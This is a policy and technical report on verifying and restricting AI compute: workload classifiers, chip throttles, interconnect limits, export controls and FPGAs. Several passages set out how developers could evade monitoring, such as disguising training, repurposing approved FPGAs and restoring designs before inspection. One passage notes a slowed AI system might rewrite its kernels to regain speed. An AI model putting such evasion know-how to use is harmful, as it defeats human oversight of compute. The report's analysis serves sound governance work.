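Users had no reason to disguise their work in any of the MIT results. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) listed classification that withstands deliberate gaming as an unsolved problem. All three 2026 studies test how well classification withstands such gaming.

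| Study | Disguises tested | Training detected | Price of hiding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | 20 types, on real GPUs | 92% on average for types new to the classifier; 43–87% for the hardest | Varies with the disguise |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Four, on one GPU | At least 99% for three of them; 48–88% for the other | 28–69% of training speed |
| Kimpson and colleagues | Eight, in simulation | At least 95% of five-minute periods in 43 of 46 settings; 27% for the most effective disguise | For the most effective disguises, 93–267% more computation in a small test |

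The lowest figures from Rahman and Tajdari come from a test in which the evader could study an earlier version of the classifier. That version missed up to 94% of the disguised training. After learning from related disguises, the classifier detected 43–87% of the training under disguises it had not seen. It caught every case when it had examples of the disguise being used. Training across several GPUs was much harder to hide, and the classifier detected at least 99.6% of it. The multi-GPU result matters more for regulation because no frontier model can be trained on a single chip.

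Gargiulo and Kulp added a rule that raised detection of their most difficult disguise to at least 98%. They wrote it after seeing how that disguise worked, so the result gives little evidence of how well they would detect a new one.

In a simulation by Kimpson and colleagues, longer monitoring made disguised runs easier to detect. The most effective disguise hid 73% of the five-minute periods, but the monitor still flagged 87% of the runs that used it within a day, at a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per run. Some of the remaining 13% would have escaped detection however long the monitoring continued. These results rely on simulated power data, and the inference part of the simulation has not been compared with a real data centre. The amount of extra computation is also uncertain, because they measured it on a model with only 30 million weights.

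In both studies that measured the effect, hiding a training workload reduced training speed by 28–69%, so a developer would need about 1.4 to 3.3 times as many chips to finish in the same time. A company racing its competitors might find this too much, but a government with chips to spare might not.

The two power-based methods take measurements from outside the chip, so the operator's software cannot change the readings. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier relies on the chip's own counters. They say that to work against an operator who controls the machine, it would need a protected way to read the counters, signatures that prevent anyone from substituting or replaying old readings, and a secure start-up for the monitoring program. Operating licences need the same protections.

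None of the three studies describes a test of forward-only training, which has no backward pass. Rahman and Tajdari's energy argument does not cover this kind of training, which would probably produce readings much closer to those of inference.

### NVIDIA's limit on Ethereum mining

NVIDIA has already sold chips that recognise a workload and slow it down. In February 2021, when cryptocurrency miners were buying graphics cards faster than the company could make them, it announced that its new RTX 3060 would detect Ethereum mining and cut mining speed by about half, without slowing games. NVIDIA later extended the limit to other cards.

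Mining was unusually easy to recognize. Miners computed the same public function repeatedly with slightly different inputs, hoping for a result that would earn a reward. Each attempt read 64 scattered 128-byte pieces of a dataset of several gigabytes, or about 8 kilobytes in total. The RTX 3060's memory can deliver 360 gigabytes per second, which allows at most about 44 million attempts per second. NVIDIA said only that the driver looked for specific attributes of the algorithm, but few games would read memory this way.

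NVIDIA also said that the driver, the chip and its firmware checked one another through a secure handshake, so that users could not remove the limit. In March 2021, the company published a test driver that included code meant for internal development, and this code lifted the limit on some systems. Third-party mining software later recovered part of the lost speed and, by May 2022, all of it.

The limit still made the cards less attractive to miners for more than a year, and Ethereum abandoned mining in September 2022. But NVIDIA had two advantages that an AI regulator would lack. First, miners could not change their program, because the Ethereum network accepted only results from that exact function. An AI developer can change a model's size, number format or order of operations and still get a useful model. Second, NVIDIA could tolerate some evasion, since every card that remained slow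 at mining was more likely to go to a gamer, whereas a single successful evasion of an AI restriction could be enough to train a forbidden model.

### Checking a declared program

If the owner has to declare what a program does before running it, the chip doesn't have to work that out itself. *Governing Through the Cloud* suggests a weaker version of this, in which cloud companies ask customers what they are running and compare the answers with their own measurements. A chip with a secure processor could require the declaration before running a program.

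The simplest check is an allow-list. A regulator or manufacturer examines a program, computes its hash (a short number that changes if any part of the program changes) and signs the hash. Before running a program, the chip recomputes the hash and refuses to run the program without a valid signature. A manufacturer could approve FPGA bitstreams in the same way.

An allow-list has to cover complete programs and, for inference, the model's weights. If it approved kernels one by one, it would have to include matrix multiplication, from which a developer can build almost any model. A list of complete programs would be very restrictive for researchers, who change their code many times a day. It suits a finished product better, such as a server that runs one approved model for a hospital.

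In 2019, Chen and co-authors published DeepAttest, an early design for checking a neural network on the device that runs it. The manufacturer slightly changes the network's weights to hide a device-specific fingerprint in them. Before the network runs, a protected part of the device extracts the fingerprint and compares it with the expected one, and the device runs the network only if the two match. The aim was commercial, to let manufacturers control which networks customers ran on their hardware. A matching fingerprint proves who approved the network, but not that the network was tested well before it was approved.

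Petrie and Aarne propose more flexible checks for FlexHEG, the design with a guarantee processor beside the accelerator. The least demanding is local scanning, which leaves the developer's program unchanged. The processor collects data such as clock cycles, power, memory use and the pattern of communication between chips, and estimates what kind of work the chips are doing. It could also store the readings and examine them again after the classifier improves, which might catch a developer who escaped detection the first time. Petrie and Aarne expect some false alarms. A developer who did not want to reveal a secret program could show that a different, harmless one sets off the same alarm.

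Declaring a workload's compute graph gives firmer evidence. The graph lists every operation in the workload, the data each one uses and every transfer between chips. The developer can declare the whole graph in advance or each operation as it happens, and the guarantee processor checks that the chips' activity matches the graph.

The last option is to restrict the software framework developers use to write their programs. Leaving out the command for a certain operation makes some forbidden workloads impossible to write. The framework could also require developers to state the number of layers and weights at the start, which would make a limit on model size easy to check. Restricting the framework avoids many false alarms, but developers would have to give up tools they already use. Petrie and Aarne also warn that adapting an existing framework such as PyTorch could introduce security flaws,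 because it wasn't designed to resist its own users.

### One training job, from declaration to certificate

Suppose a rule allows training runs of up to 10^23 FLOP, and a developer wants to train a model with 8 billion weights on a trillion tokens. Training uses each weight in three multiplications and three additions per token, or 6 FLOP. The total is

6 × (8 × 10^9) × 10^12 = 4.8 × 10^22 FLOP.

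On 1,000 chips that each sustain 4 × 10^14 FLOP/s, the job takes 120,000 seconds, or about 33 hours. With the compute-graph check and the method for counting FLOP that Petrie and Aarne describe, it would go as follows:

1. The developer's software declares the compute graph. For each layer, the graph contains the forward multiplication XW and the two backward multiplications, GWᵀ and XᵀG. The guarantee processors add up the operations and find that the total is below the limit.
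2. Every accelerator switches off and on again, which erases data left over from earlier work. Its guarantee processor creates a new session number and sets its FLOP count to zero.
3. The training text enters the cluster. The processors record its hash, and an auditor who has sampled the text confirms that it is ordinary human writing.
4. As the chips work, each guarantee processor recalculates small, randomly chosen parts of the results and compares them with what the accelerator produced.
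5. Whenever a chip sends data to another, it attaches its list of session numbers and FLOP counts. The receiver adds any new sessions to its own list and, for each session, keeps the highest count it has seen.
6. When the model leaves the cluster, it carries a signed certificate with the full list.

The random checks in step 4 can take little computation. Recalculating one entry of a 4,096 by 4,096 result takes 8,192 FLOP, while the complete multiplication takes 137 billion. If an accelerator returned false values for 1% of the entries, 500 random checks would have a 0.99^500 chance, or about 0.7%, of missing all of them. The checks would add 0.003% to the arithmetic. If the developer had declared the job as inference, the graph would contain only XW, and the backward multiplications would not match it.

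The lists in step 5 prevent double counting. Suppose chip A does 2,000 FLOP and sends its result to chip B, which does another 1,000 and sends its result back. If each chip kept only a running total, A would add B's total of 3,000 to its own 2,000 and get 5,000, although the two have done only 3,000. With separate entries for A and B, the sum stays correct.

The hashes in step 3 also prevent a developer from stopping just below the limit, saving the half-trained model and bringing it back as "data" for a new job. Petrie and Aarne suggest accepting outside data only if an auditor has examined it or it is several months old. They calculate that with a limit of 10^26 FLOP and a three-month delay, reaching 10^27 FLOP in stages would take at least 30 months.

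The list of FLOP counts takes only about 28 kilobytes for 1,000 chips. Petrie and Aarne estimate that the complete compute graph for this job would take 1.2 terabytes, assuming that each chip runs ten kernels per second and that each kernel takes a kilobyte to describe. That estimate may be far too low, because the multiplication in the earlier examples takes an H100 only 139 microseconds, so a chip could run about 7,000 of them per second. The processors would have to compress the record, which should be possible because training repeats the same steps.

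Nobody has built this system. Petrie and Aarne list an accurate compute graph and automated checking as future projects. Even if the system worked perfectly, the certificate would show how much computation went into the model and roughly what kind. A model trained on chemistry papers can have the same compute graph as one trained on novels, so only the auditor's sample would reveal the difference.

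### What theory rules out

Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, limits what any checker can learn by examining a program. If some programs have a given property of what they compute, such as "outputs a trained model", and others do not, no checker can correctly determine for every possible program whether it has that property.

A checker that could tell whether any given program will output a trained model could also solve a problem known to be unsolvable. Given any program P, one can write a program Q that runs P, discards its result, and then trains a small model and outputs it. Q outputs a trained model if and only if P finishes, so checking Q would reveal whether P ever finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can determine this for all programs, so the checker cannot exist.

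The theorem does not affect an allow-list, because comparing a program's hash with a list doesn't require working out what the program does. It doesn't affect a limit on resources either, because a meter stops the chip after 10^21 FLOP regardless of the program. Every program eventually stops under such a limit, so one could in principle find out what a program does by running it, but identifying a forbidden training run this way would mean carrying it out.

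A checker can also avoid the problem by rejecting every program it cannot analyse. Harmless programs would sometimes be rejected, and developers would have to write theirs in a form that the checker can analyse, for example by using a restricted framework. Petrie and Aarne add that recording operations while a program runs removes the need to predict which path it will take. They consider it unclear how much Rice's theorem matters for accelerator workloads, which are mostly long sequences of simple operations on large matrices.

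The more serious difficulty is that danger often depends on how a program is used, not on the program itself. The same model, running the same kernels, can help one user repair a security flaw and another exploit it. The two workloads differ only in their input and output text.

### Can a check single out only the risky uses?

David Schneider-Joseph says he played a leading role in advising the US government on export controls for AI chips, and that he spent many months looking for a technical way to identify or prevent only the excessively risky uses of those chips while preserving the privacy and freedom of nearly everyone else. In *Draconian measures can increase the risk of irrevocable catastrophe*, he concludes that there is probably no such method and writes that he knows of no meaningful precedent for one in the history of computing.

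Schneider-Joseph compares chips with uranium. Uranium in large quantities has two main uses, bombs and electricity, and inspectors can make sure that it goes only to power stations without watching what people do with the electricity. AI chips, like electricity, are a general-purpose technology, so strict control of their use means watching the users. He fears that whoever ran such a system could use it to entrench an authoritarian government. He still thinks some export controls and identity checks on customers are justifiable.

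Some of the evidence above supports him. The classifiers recognise training, but most training is harmless, and some inference is dangerous. Rahman and Tajdari point out that their counters reveal nothing about a model's weights or data. This protects privacy, but it also means the counters cannot distinguish a risky training run from a safe one of the same size.

Harack, Trager and colleagues give the strongest reply in *Verification for International AI Governance*. They accept that states cannot verify rules about computations in data centres today, but judge that this would be possible after about five years of serious effort. Under their proposal, a data centre's chips or network equipment record hashes of the programs, models and data while it works. Later, the operator sends the originals in encrypted form to a neutral data centre that both sides have built and inspected together.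 Computers there confirm that the originals match the hashes, test them against the agreed rules, and reveal only the result to the other side.

One version uses the confidential computing features that some leading AI chips already have. The other needs new network hardware, which Harack and colleagues think engineers might design and install within months. They are much less hopeful about adding new mechanisms to the AI chips themselves, because this would take years and no outsider can confirm the complete structure of an advanced chip without destroying it. Their plan checks work after it has run, so it would expose a broken agreement but would not make a chip refuse a job.

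If the plan works, it would address Schneider-Joseph's objection about secrecy, since a company or government could prove that it had followed a rule without revealing its models. It would not settle whether anyone can write a rule that covers only the risky uses. A limit on FLOP is easy to check and would affect only very large projects. A rule against helping with cyberattacks would require the neutral computers to examine conversations between users and models. Harack and colleagues would count this as preserving privacy because no person would have to read the conversations. Someone who shares Schneider-Joseph's fears could reply that having a machine examine every conversation is already the intrusion he warns about.

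## Can a chip be made slow at some workloads and fast at others?

A chip can slow some workloads more than others without identifying their purpose, because different resources limit their speed. Training is mostly limited by how fast the chip does arithmetic, and writing an answer for one user by how fast it reads memory. Work spread over many chips may be limited by the links between them. Restricting one of these resources does not require recognising a particular program, as NVIDIA's limit on Ethereum mining did.

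### Operations per byte

Arithmetic intensity is the number of operations a workload performs for each byte it moves between the chip and its main memory. Suppose a chip multiplies an *n* by *n* weight matrix by *b* tokens, at two bytes per number. It performs 2*bn*² FLOP. It reads 2*n*² bytes of weights and 2*bn* bytes of inputs, and writes 2*bn* bytes of results. The intensity is therefore

I = 2bn² / (2n² + 4bn) = bn / (n + 2b)

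If a chip can do P FLOP/s, its memory delivers B bytes per second, and a workload does I FLOP per byte it moves (its arithmetic intensity), the chip's speed cannot exceed the smaller of P and I × B. On an H100, these two limits are equal at about 295 FLOP per byte. When multiplying by a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, the chip reaches that intensity at about 345 tokens. Memory bandwidth limits its speed with fewer tokens, and arithmetic throughput limits it with more.

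| Work with one 4,096 by 4,096 matrix | FLOP per byte | Full speed | Arithmetic cut to 1/8 | Memory bandwidth cut to 1/8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing one token for one user | 1 | 10 µs | 10 µs | 80 µs |
| Writing one token each for 64 users | 62 | 10 µs | 17 µs | 83 µs |
| Reading a prompt of 4,096 tokens | 1,365 | 139 µs | 1,110 µs | 240 µs |
| Training on 4,096 tokens | 1,365 | 417 µs | 3,330 µs | 721 µs |

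Cutting a chip's arithmetic rate to an eighth makes the multiplications in training take eight times as long but doesn't slow down an answer for one user. Cutting memory bandwidth to an eighth makes the answer take eight times as long, but the training multiplications take only 1.7 times as long. Halving memory bandwidth would not slow those multiplications at all, but it would slow the step that updates the weights, because that step moves many bytes and does few operations.

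Neither limit separates training from inference as such. Both affect the processing of a long prompt the same way they affect training, and they have nearly the same effect on a busy server that writes answers for hundreds of users at once.

The table assumes that the chip fetches each number from main memory only once, which depends on the caches that hold data needed by several cores. A chip with too little cache has to fetch the same numbers repeatedly, which lowers its arithmetic intensity.

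### Throttling the caches

Ma and Forzani used this dependence on caches in their July 2026 design for slowing a misbehaving AI system. They simulated an A100 in Accel-Sim, which models a GPU clock cycle by clock cycle. They ran kernels from CUTLASS, NVIDIA's library of highly optimised matrix code, with matrix sizes taken from DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B. For the detailed tests, they used one multiplication on 4,096 tokens, to represent reading a prompt, and one on 128 tokens, to represent writing answers for 128 users at once.

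They then reduced one resource at a time, down to an eighth of its normal level, or raised a delay up to eightfold. Based on the results, they selected four controls, three on the L2 cache and one on the small "shared memory" inside each core.

| Control | How it works | Speed lost reading a prompt | Speed lost generating tokens | Added flip-flops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2 size | Keeps new data out of up to 14 of the cache's 16 sections | 80% | 3% | 5,120 |
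| L2 delay | Holds each request for a set number of cycles | 3% | 80% | 10,680 |
| L2 bandwidth | Releases at most one response every few cycles | 66% | 19% | 10,400 |
| Shared memory access | Lets a core use 4 memory banks at once instead of 32 | 63% | 17% | None |

Work that loses 80% of its speed takes five times as long. A smaller L2 cache mainly slows prompt processing, because the cores reuse the same parts of the matrices many times. It hardly affects generation, when they use each weight only briefly. A longer delay in fetching data mainly slows generation, because the cores have little other arithmetic to do while they wait, unlike when they process a prompt.

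The changeover occurs between 512 and 1,024 tokens per multiplication, so an operator who wanted to slow both kinds of work would need more than one control. Most pairs of cuts left more speed than multiplying their separate effects would predict, because both cuts acted on the same bottleneck. For example, multiplying the effects of two cuts that each halve the speed predicts that a quarter of it will remain. Combining a smaller L2 cache with slower main memory left less speed than predicted when the chip was reading prompts, because the smaller cache made the chip use main memory more often.

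Other controls were stronger but less selective. Slowing the clock of the network inside the chip cut prompt processing speed by 87% and generation speed by 59%. Switching off cores slowed almost every program that Ma and Forzani tried. The four chosen controls slowed six non-AI programs, from science, graphics and format conversion, far less than they slowed the language model kernels. One physics simulation was an exception because it also relies on shared memory. All six were small NVIDIA sample programs run with default settings, so this was a mild test. A scientific program that mostly multiplies large matrices would use the cache as a language model does, and would probably slow down as much.

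The controls take effect quickly. Prompt speed settled within about 5,000 clock cycles of a cut in shared memory access and 5,000 to 7,000 cycles of a cut in L2 bandwidth. A cut in L2 size took about 80,000 cycles, because data already in the closed sections stayed usable until the chip replaced it. Ma and Forzani give this delay as about 50 milliseconds, but at the A100's 1.41 billion cycles per second it is about 57 microseconds. The extra circuits are tiny, since a flip-flop uses a few dozen transistors and the A100 has 54 billion.

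These results all come from simulation. Ma and Forzani estimated the effect on complete models by adding up the simulated times of the main kernels, and found losses similar to those in the detailed tests. They did not test training, but its large multiplications resemble those for reading a prompt, so a smaller cache would probably slow training too.

The design still relies on a trustworthy trigger and on hardware that nobody can alter. Ma and Forzani argue that an AI system could not recover much speed by rewriting its kernels, because the kernels they tested already adapt to the hardware, but they report no experiment on this. The system could also switch to a smaller model, but they would count that as a success for the design because the smaller model would be less capable.

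A slowed system can still finish its task, and five times as many chips would make up for an 80% loss of speed. The controls are therefore better suited to an emergency, when the operator needs time to investigate, than to a permanent ban. They could also serve as the penalty for an expired operating licence.

### Limits on the links between chips

A developer can make up for slow chips by buying more, but only if the chips can work together. In 2024, Kulp and co-authors at RAND proposed a "fixed set", a group of chips that exchange data at full speed with one another but only slowly with anything outside. As O'Gara and colleagues describe it, the manufacturer authorises each chip to connect only to others in its group, or pod, and the chips stop working if they detect an unauthorised change. Chips could instead encrypt everything they send, so that whoever issues the decryption keys decides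 how many chips can work together. Future accelerators may have the necessary circuits anyway, because developers want to protect models that run across several GPUs.

Ansari traces the suggested ceiling of 1 gigabyte per second outside the pod to a US Commerce Department request for comments. A model with 70 billion weights has 140 gigabytes of gradients, which take 140 seconds to send at that rate, compared with 0.16 seconds at a full 900 gigabytes per second in one direction. If the arithmetic for a training step takes six seconds and the chips exchange gradients after every step, the run becomes about 24 times slower. But if they exchange updates only once every 500 steps, the delay averages 0.28 seconds a step and the run takes less than 5% longer.

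Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, allow for such methods and arrive at a much lower limit. They start from Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained in pods of 128 H100s:

1. Each training step took about 6.2 seconds and produced some 810 gigabytes of gradients, so a pod had to send and receive about 131 gigabytes per second.
2. If the same pod only read prompts, it would take in about 40,000 tokens per second. At 17 bits per token, that is 85 kilobytes per second, about 1.5 million times less.
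3. A developer trying to save bandwidth might exchange updates 100 times less often and compress them 100-fold. The pod would then need 13.1 megabytes per second.
4. A limit of 125 kilobytes per second (1 megabit per second) in each direction lets the text through but makes even this economical training about 100 times slower.

By this calculation, a ceiling of 1 gigabyte per second would be ineffective, because the economical run would use little more than 1% of it. Scher and Thiergart present their own limit as an illustration and expect it would have to change as training methods improve.

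They also consider a developer who divides the model by layers instead of giving every pod a full copy. The pods then exchange activations, which are smaller than a full set of gradients but far larger than text. With a model designed for this purpose and 100-fold compression, a bandwidth of 125 kilobytes per second would allow training on about 1,250 tokens per second, compared with 2.6 million per second when Meta trained Llama.

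Such a low limit is inconvenient even for permitted work. Loading Llama 3.1 405B into a pod would take 75 days, so Scher and Thiergart suggest a switch that restores full bandwidth periodically, perhaps every 48 hours. Pods that produce images or video might exceed the limit and need separate supervision. A model too large for one pod would also run very slowly.

Scher and Thiergart would put the limit in the network equipment, where inspectors and cameras can check it. This works with existing chips, and they think it could be ready in less than two years. Inspectors would also have to rule out hidden connections, for instance by enclosing each pod in a metal cage that blocks radio signals. A government that abandoned the agreement could put the fast cables back. Limits inside the chip would be harder to reverse, but Ansari rates them as speculative and finds no published analysis of what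 bandwidth would stop frontier training without affecting legitimate scientific computing.

### Training with less communication

The figure of 500 steps comes from DiLoCo, a method that Douillard and co-authors at Google DeepMind introduced in 2023. Each group of chips trains its own copy of the model on different data. After several hundred steps, each group sends out the change in its weights over those steps. The groups apply the average of these changes to the shared model and begin again.

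Scher and Thiergart report that DiLoCo with 500 steps between exchanges performed about as well as ordinary training on a model with 150 million weights. In a 2024 replication with 1.1 billion weights, the model was slightly worse than the baseline at 125 steps, and the gap was larger at 500. Compressing the gradients can reduce communication further. One method shrank them 117-fold without harming the result, although its developers tested it on fine-tuning, not on training from scratch. Scher and Thiergart think DiLoCo and compression together could cut communication about 10,000-fold, but they concede that multiplying the two reductions is imprecise.

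Later results have favoured the developer over the regulator. In 2025, Douillard and co-authors published a version of DiLoCo that sends the model in portions while the chips keep calculating, and reported that it needs about a hundredth of the usual bandwidth. Al Ramiah and colleagues argue that this undermines the main premise of fixed sets, and now expect them to bring only modest benefits in the near term. Another Google study that year found that DiLoCo's disadvantage shrinks as models grow.

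In March 2026, the Covenant project reported the largest public example of training over the ordinary internet, a model with 72 billion weights, compared with the 10-billion-weight models in Ansari's survey. Training a model of that size on about 1.1 trillion tokens, as the project did, takes about 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, a twentieth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk. No public run has shown that this method works for frontier-scale models, but a bandwidth ceiling of 1 gigabyte per second would not have stopped the Covenant run.

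Scher and Thiergart doubt that training will ever need as little communication as generating text does, so a low enough limit could keep working. They worry more that training could come to consist mostly of inference, which would stay under the limit. This would happen if developers spent most of their computation generating text or trying out answers for a model to learn from, as reinforcement learning already does to a large extent.

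### A treaty's list of restrictions

A draft treaty on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book arguing that superintelligent AI would kill everyone, would combine several such limits. An international agency could restrict the bandwidth and delay between chips, their FLOP/s and their memory bandwidth. These limits are meant to distinguish permitted inference from prohibited training. The agency could also restrict the precision of the chips' numbers, a limit meant to distinguish AI from other computing.

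*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes banning training runs above 10^24 FLOP, requiring approval for those above 10^22, and allowing no more than the equivalent of 16 H100s outside monitored facilities. At 4 × 10^14 FLOP/s each, 16 H100s would take about five years to reach 10^24 FLOP but only 18 days to reach 10^22. Operating restrictions would matter most in the monitored facilities, which could have thousands of chips.

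| Restriction | What it slows most | What it would also hinder | What could continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less bandwidth between chips | Training across many pods | Models too large for one pod, image and video services, simulations that span many chips | Work inside a pod and, unless the limit is very low, low-communication training |
| More delay between chips | Work with frequent small exchanges | Answers from a model divided among pods | Training that exchanges gradients once per step |
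| Fewer FLOP/s | Training | Reading long documents, serving many users at once, simulations | Answers for a few users at a time |
| Less memory bandwidth | Generating tokens | Most chatbots, and simulations that move a lot of data | Most of the arithmetic in training |
| No low-precision arithmetic | Nearly all current AI | Permitted AI, including scientific models | Simulations in 64-bit numbers, and AI at lower speed |

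Adding delay to messages between pods can work against its stated purpose by slowing inference more than training. Scher and Thiergart note that training with a full copy of the model in each pod tolerates delay well, because the pods communicate only twice per training step. If each message took an extra 10 milliseconds, a six-second step would take 20 milliseconds longer, or 0.3%. With the same delay, a model divided among eight pods would take about 80 milliseconds longer to generate each token, which would limit each user to 12 tokens per second. Added delay therefore separates training from inference only if the permitted models fit inside a single pod.

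A memory limit has the same fault. In the H100 example, halving the memory bandwidth would halve the speed at which the chip generates an answer for one user, but would not slow the multiplications used in training. The limit would be more useful against reinforcement learning, because the chips spend much of their time generating answers.

A cap on FLOP/s fits the purpose better. With its arithmetic rate cut to an eighth, an H100 could still generate answers for up to about 37 users at once without slowing down. But a cloud company serves many more users per chip and would have to buy more chips to make up for the cap. Those chips could also train models, so the agency would also need to limit their number or their links.

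A program's numerical precision is a good guide to whether it is AI, but blocking low-precision arithmetic would be a weak restriction, since an A100 could still train a model slowly on its ordinary 32-bit circuits. Allowing only low precision would exclude many simulations and make training awkward but not impossible.

If none of these methods can make the agency confident that chips are doing only permitted work, the draft requires the chips' owner to switch them off and inspectors to verify that they stay off.

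### Chips slowed for export

NVIDIA has already sold chips with some of these limits, because US export rules set thresholds for speed. The rules use a measure called total processing performance:

TPP = 2 × M × L

TPP is 2 × M × L, where M is the number of multiply-accumulate operations the chip does, in trillions per second, and L is the length in bits of the numbers it uses. A multiply-accumulate counts as two operations, so 2 × M is the chip's speed in trillions of FLOP/s. An H100 does 990 trillion FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers, which gives a TPP of about 15,800. It is twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP stays the same, and a designer cannot lower the score by advertising a shorter format.

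| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth | Links |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,800 | 3.35 TB/s | 900 GB/s |
| H800 | 15,800 | 3.35 TB/s | 400 GB/s |
| H20 | 2,368 | 4.0 TB/s | 900 GB/s |
| H200 | 15,800 | 4.8 TB/s | 900 GB/s |

The first rules, from October 2022, restricted chips that had both a processing performance of at least 4,800 and links of at least 600 gigabytes per second. NVIDIA responded with the H800, which matched the H100's speed at AI arithmetic but had slower links. The Chinese company DeepSeek then trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s in about two months. Its engineers reserved 20 of each chip's 132 cores for communication and arranged for most data to travel while the other cores were calculating. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues estimate that training R1, the reasoning model that DeepSeek built on V3, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, four times the limit above which they propose to ban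 training.

This is strong evidence that slightly slower links do not prevent large training runs. It is weaker evidence about whether a fixed set would prevent them, because the H800's links were still 400 times as fast as the suggested ceiling.

A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that writes the export rules, replaced the criteria in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). Slower links no longer exempted a chip, and the main test became processing performance, together with performance per unit of chip area. NVIDIA's next chip for China, the H20, had full-speed links and faster memory than the H100, but only 15% of the H100's arithmetic speed.

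The H20 is close to a real example of the treaty's FLOP/s cap. It can fetch the 4,096 by 4,096 matrix from memory in 8.4 microseconds, compared with 10 for the H100, so it should write an answer for one user slightly faster. But multiplying the matrix by 4,096 tokens takes the H20 at least 929 microseconds, nearly seven times as long as on an H100.

Developers nonetheless trained models on the H20. *Whack-a-Chip* (Gupta, Walker and Reddie, 2024) reports that the documentation in Tencent's code release for Hunyuan-Large, then among the best openly available models, names the H20 as the training chip. Tencent used a design that activates only part of the model for each token, calculated in 16-bit numbers, and divided the model among many GPUs. With about 52 billion weights active per token and 7 trillion training tokens, training required about 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP. If chips sustain 40% of their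 peak rate, 10,000 H20s would take about 43 days to do this, and 10,000 H100s would take just over six days.

Gupta and colleagues conclude that controls based on hardware thresholds are futile, because better software makes up for slower chips. Their case shows that the H20's limit did not prevent a large training run, but the limit may still have had an effect, since the same software would also save time on an H100. They also describe the H20 as having three-quarters of the H100's performance, which greatly understates the cut in arithmetic speed.

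Another of their examples is a limit set in software. NVIDIA's drivers prevented its consumer graphics cards from exchanging data directly, although the hardware could do so. In June 2024, a start-up published modified drivers that allowed the exchange. The H20's arithmetic speed, by contrast, is limited in the chip as sold, so new drivers cannot increase it.

Regulators then began to regulate memory, which the processing threshold did not cover. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* of December 2024 added controls on high-bandwidth memory, the fast kind that AI chips use. In April 2025, the government began to require licences for the H20 because of its memory and link speeds, then allowed sales again that summer. A broader rule from January 2025, which would have sorted countries into tiers,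 is now defunct, according to AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025).

The thresholds for China are now much higher. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect on 15 January, officials review exports to China and Macau case by case if a chip's TPP is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Chips that reach either limit still face a presumption of denial. NVIDIA's H200, which has 6.7 times the H20's processing performance, and AMD's MI325X, which falls just below both limits, now qualify for case-by-case review.

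An independent laboratory in the United States must test samples from each shipment to confirm their speed. A permanent limit has an advantage here over one that software or a licence controls, because a test before export can establish what the chip will be able to do afterwards.

Limiting the speed of each chip doesn't limit how much computing power a buyer can assemble, so the rule also caps total shipments of each product to China and Macau at half of what its maker has sold for use in the United States. Buyers must screen their customers and prevent unauthorised remote access. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) warns that the licensing requirements are difficult to audit and enforce once the chips are in China, and that the sales will improve the country's ability to develop frontier models.

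## How can reconfigurable chips escape these limits, and at what cost?

NVIDIA set the H20's arithmetic speed before the chip left the factory, and the buyer cannot raise it. An FPGA, by contrast, becomes an AI accelerator only when someone loads a bitstream that configures it as one, and the owner can load a different bitstream later. A limit designed for accelerators may therefore not affect it. Using FPGAs to escape such limits would be very expensive for a frontier training run, but one board is enough to run a small model.

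### Which limits survive reconfiguration

Ma and Forzani's throttle works mostly by shrinking or delaying a GPU's L2 cache. An FPGA has no L2 cache unless the owner's design includes one, and an owner who wants speed would leave out the throttle. Checking instructions fails too, because a circuit wired for one kind of calculation fetches no instructions. An FPGA board's firmware loads the bitstream and manages power, but it receives no kernels to inspect.

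The manufacturer's stated purpose is also a poor guide to whether a reconfigurable chip can run AI. AMD's *Alveo V80 Data Center Accelerator Cards Data Sheet* (2024) lists six uses for the V80, including genomic sequencing, packet processing and storage. AI is not among them, but He et al. turned the card into an accelerator for the language model Qwen 3.

Other parts of an FPGA stay fixed. The V80's memory, network ports, DSP blocks and management controller are ready-made circuits that a bitstream can use but not redesign. Some FPGAs also contain AI engines, which are small processors that execute instructions for matrix arithmetic. According to AMD Xilinx's *Versal AI Core Product Selection Guide* (2022), the VC2802 chip's AI engines do up to 202 trillion 8-bit operations per second, and its DSP blocks do up to 9.1 trillion. A limit inside the engines could therefore remove about 96% of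 that chip's listed 8-bit arithmetic. It would not affect a V80, which has no AI engines.

A licence check or throttle in an FPGA's fixed parts would work whatever circuit the owner loaded. Recognising the workload is harder, because Rahman and Tajdari's classifier reads counters that NVIDIA builds into its GPUs, while most of the activity on an FPGA happens in circuits that have only the counters the owner designed in. A power meter outside the board would still give readings, but the classifier would first need training on readings from FPGAs, and two bitstreams for the same model could draw power quite differently.

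### Buying a substitute or changing a chip's function

A developer can avoid restricted accelerators by buying FPGAs instead. This involves no tampering, and it works only because the rule restricting accelerators doesn't cover FPGAs, so a regulator could extend the rule. A training cluster also needs a very large order of FPGAs, which leaves traces.

The other route is for an owner to load an AI design onto FPGAs that a regulator has already approved for something else, such as inspecting network traffic. The regulator has no new purchase to notice, the board looks the same from the outside, and the owner could restore the approved design before an inspector arrives. A single inspection is therefore not enough, and the regulator needs a trustworthy record of every bitstream the chip has loaded.

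Few organisations own enough FPGAs to repurpose them for a large project, but some cloud companies might. Microsoft's Project Brainwave ran neural networks on FPGAs for the Bing search engine and Azure cloud, as *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) recounts. FPGAs can also have legitimate uses alongside GPUs. *Understand and Accelerate Memory Processing Pipeline for Large Language Model Inference* reports that, in tests of systems that search stored text, adding an FPGA helped more as the system handled more requests at once. Inspectors therefore can't treat the presence of FPGAs in an AI data centre as evidence of evasion.

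### Published results on FPGAs

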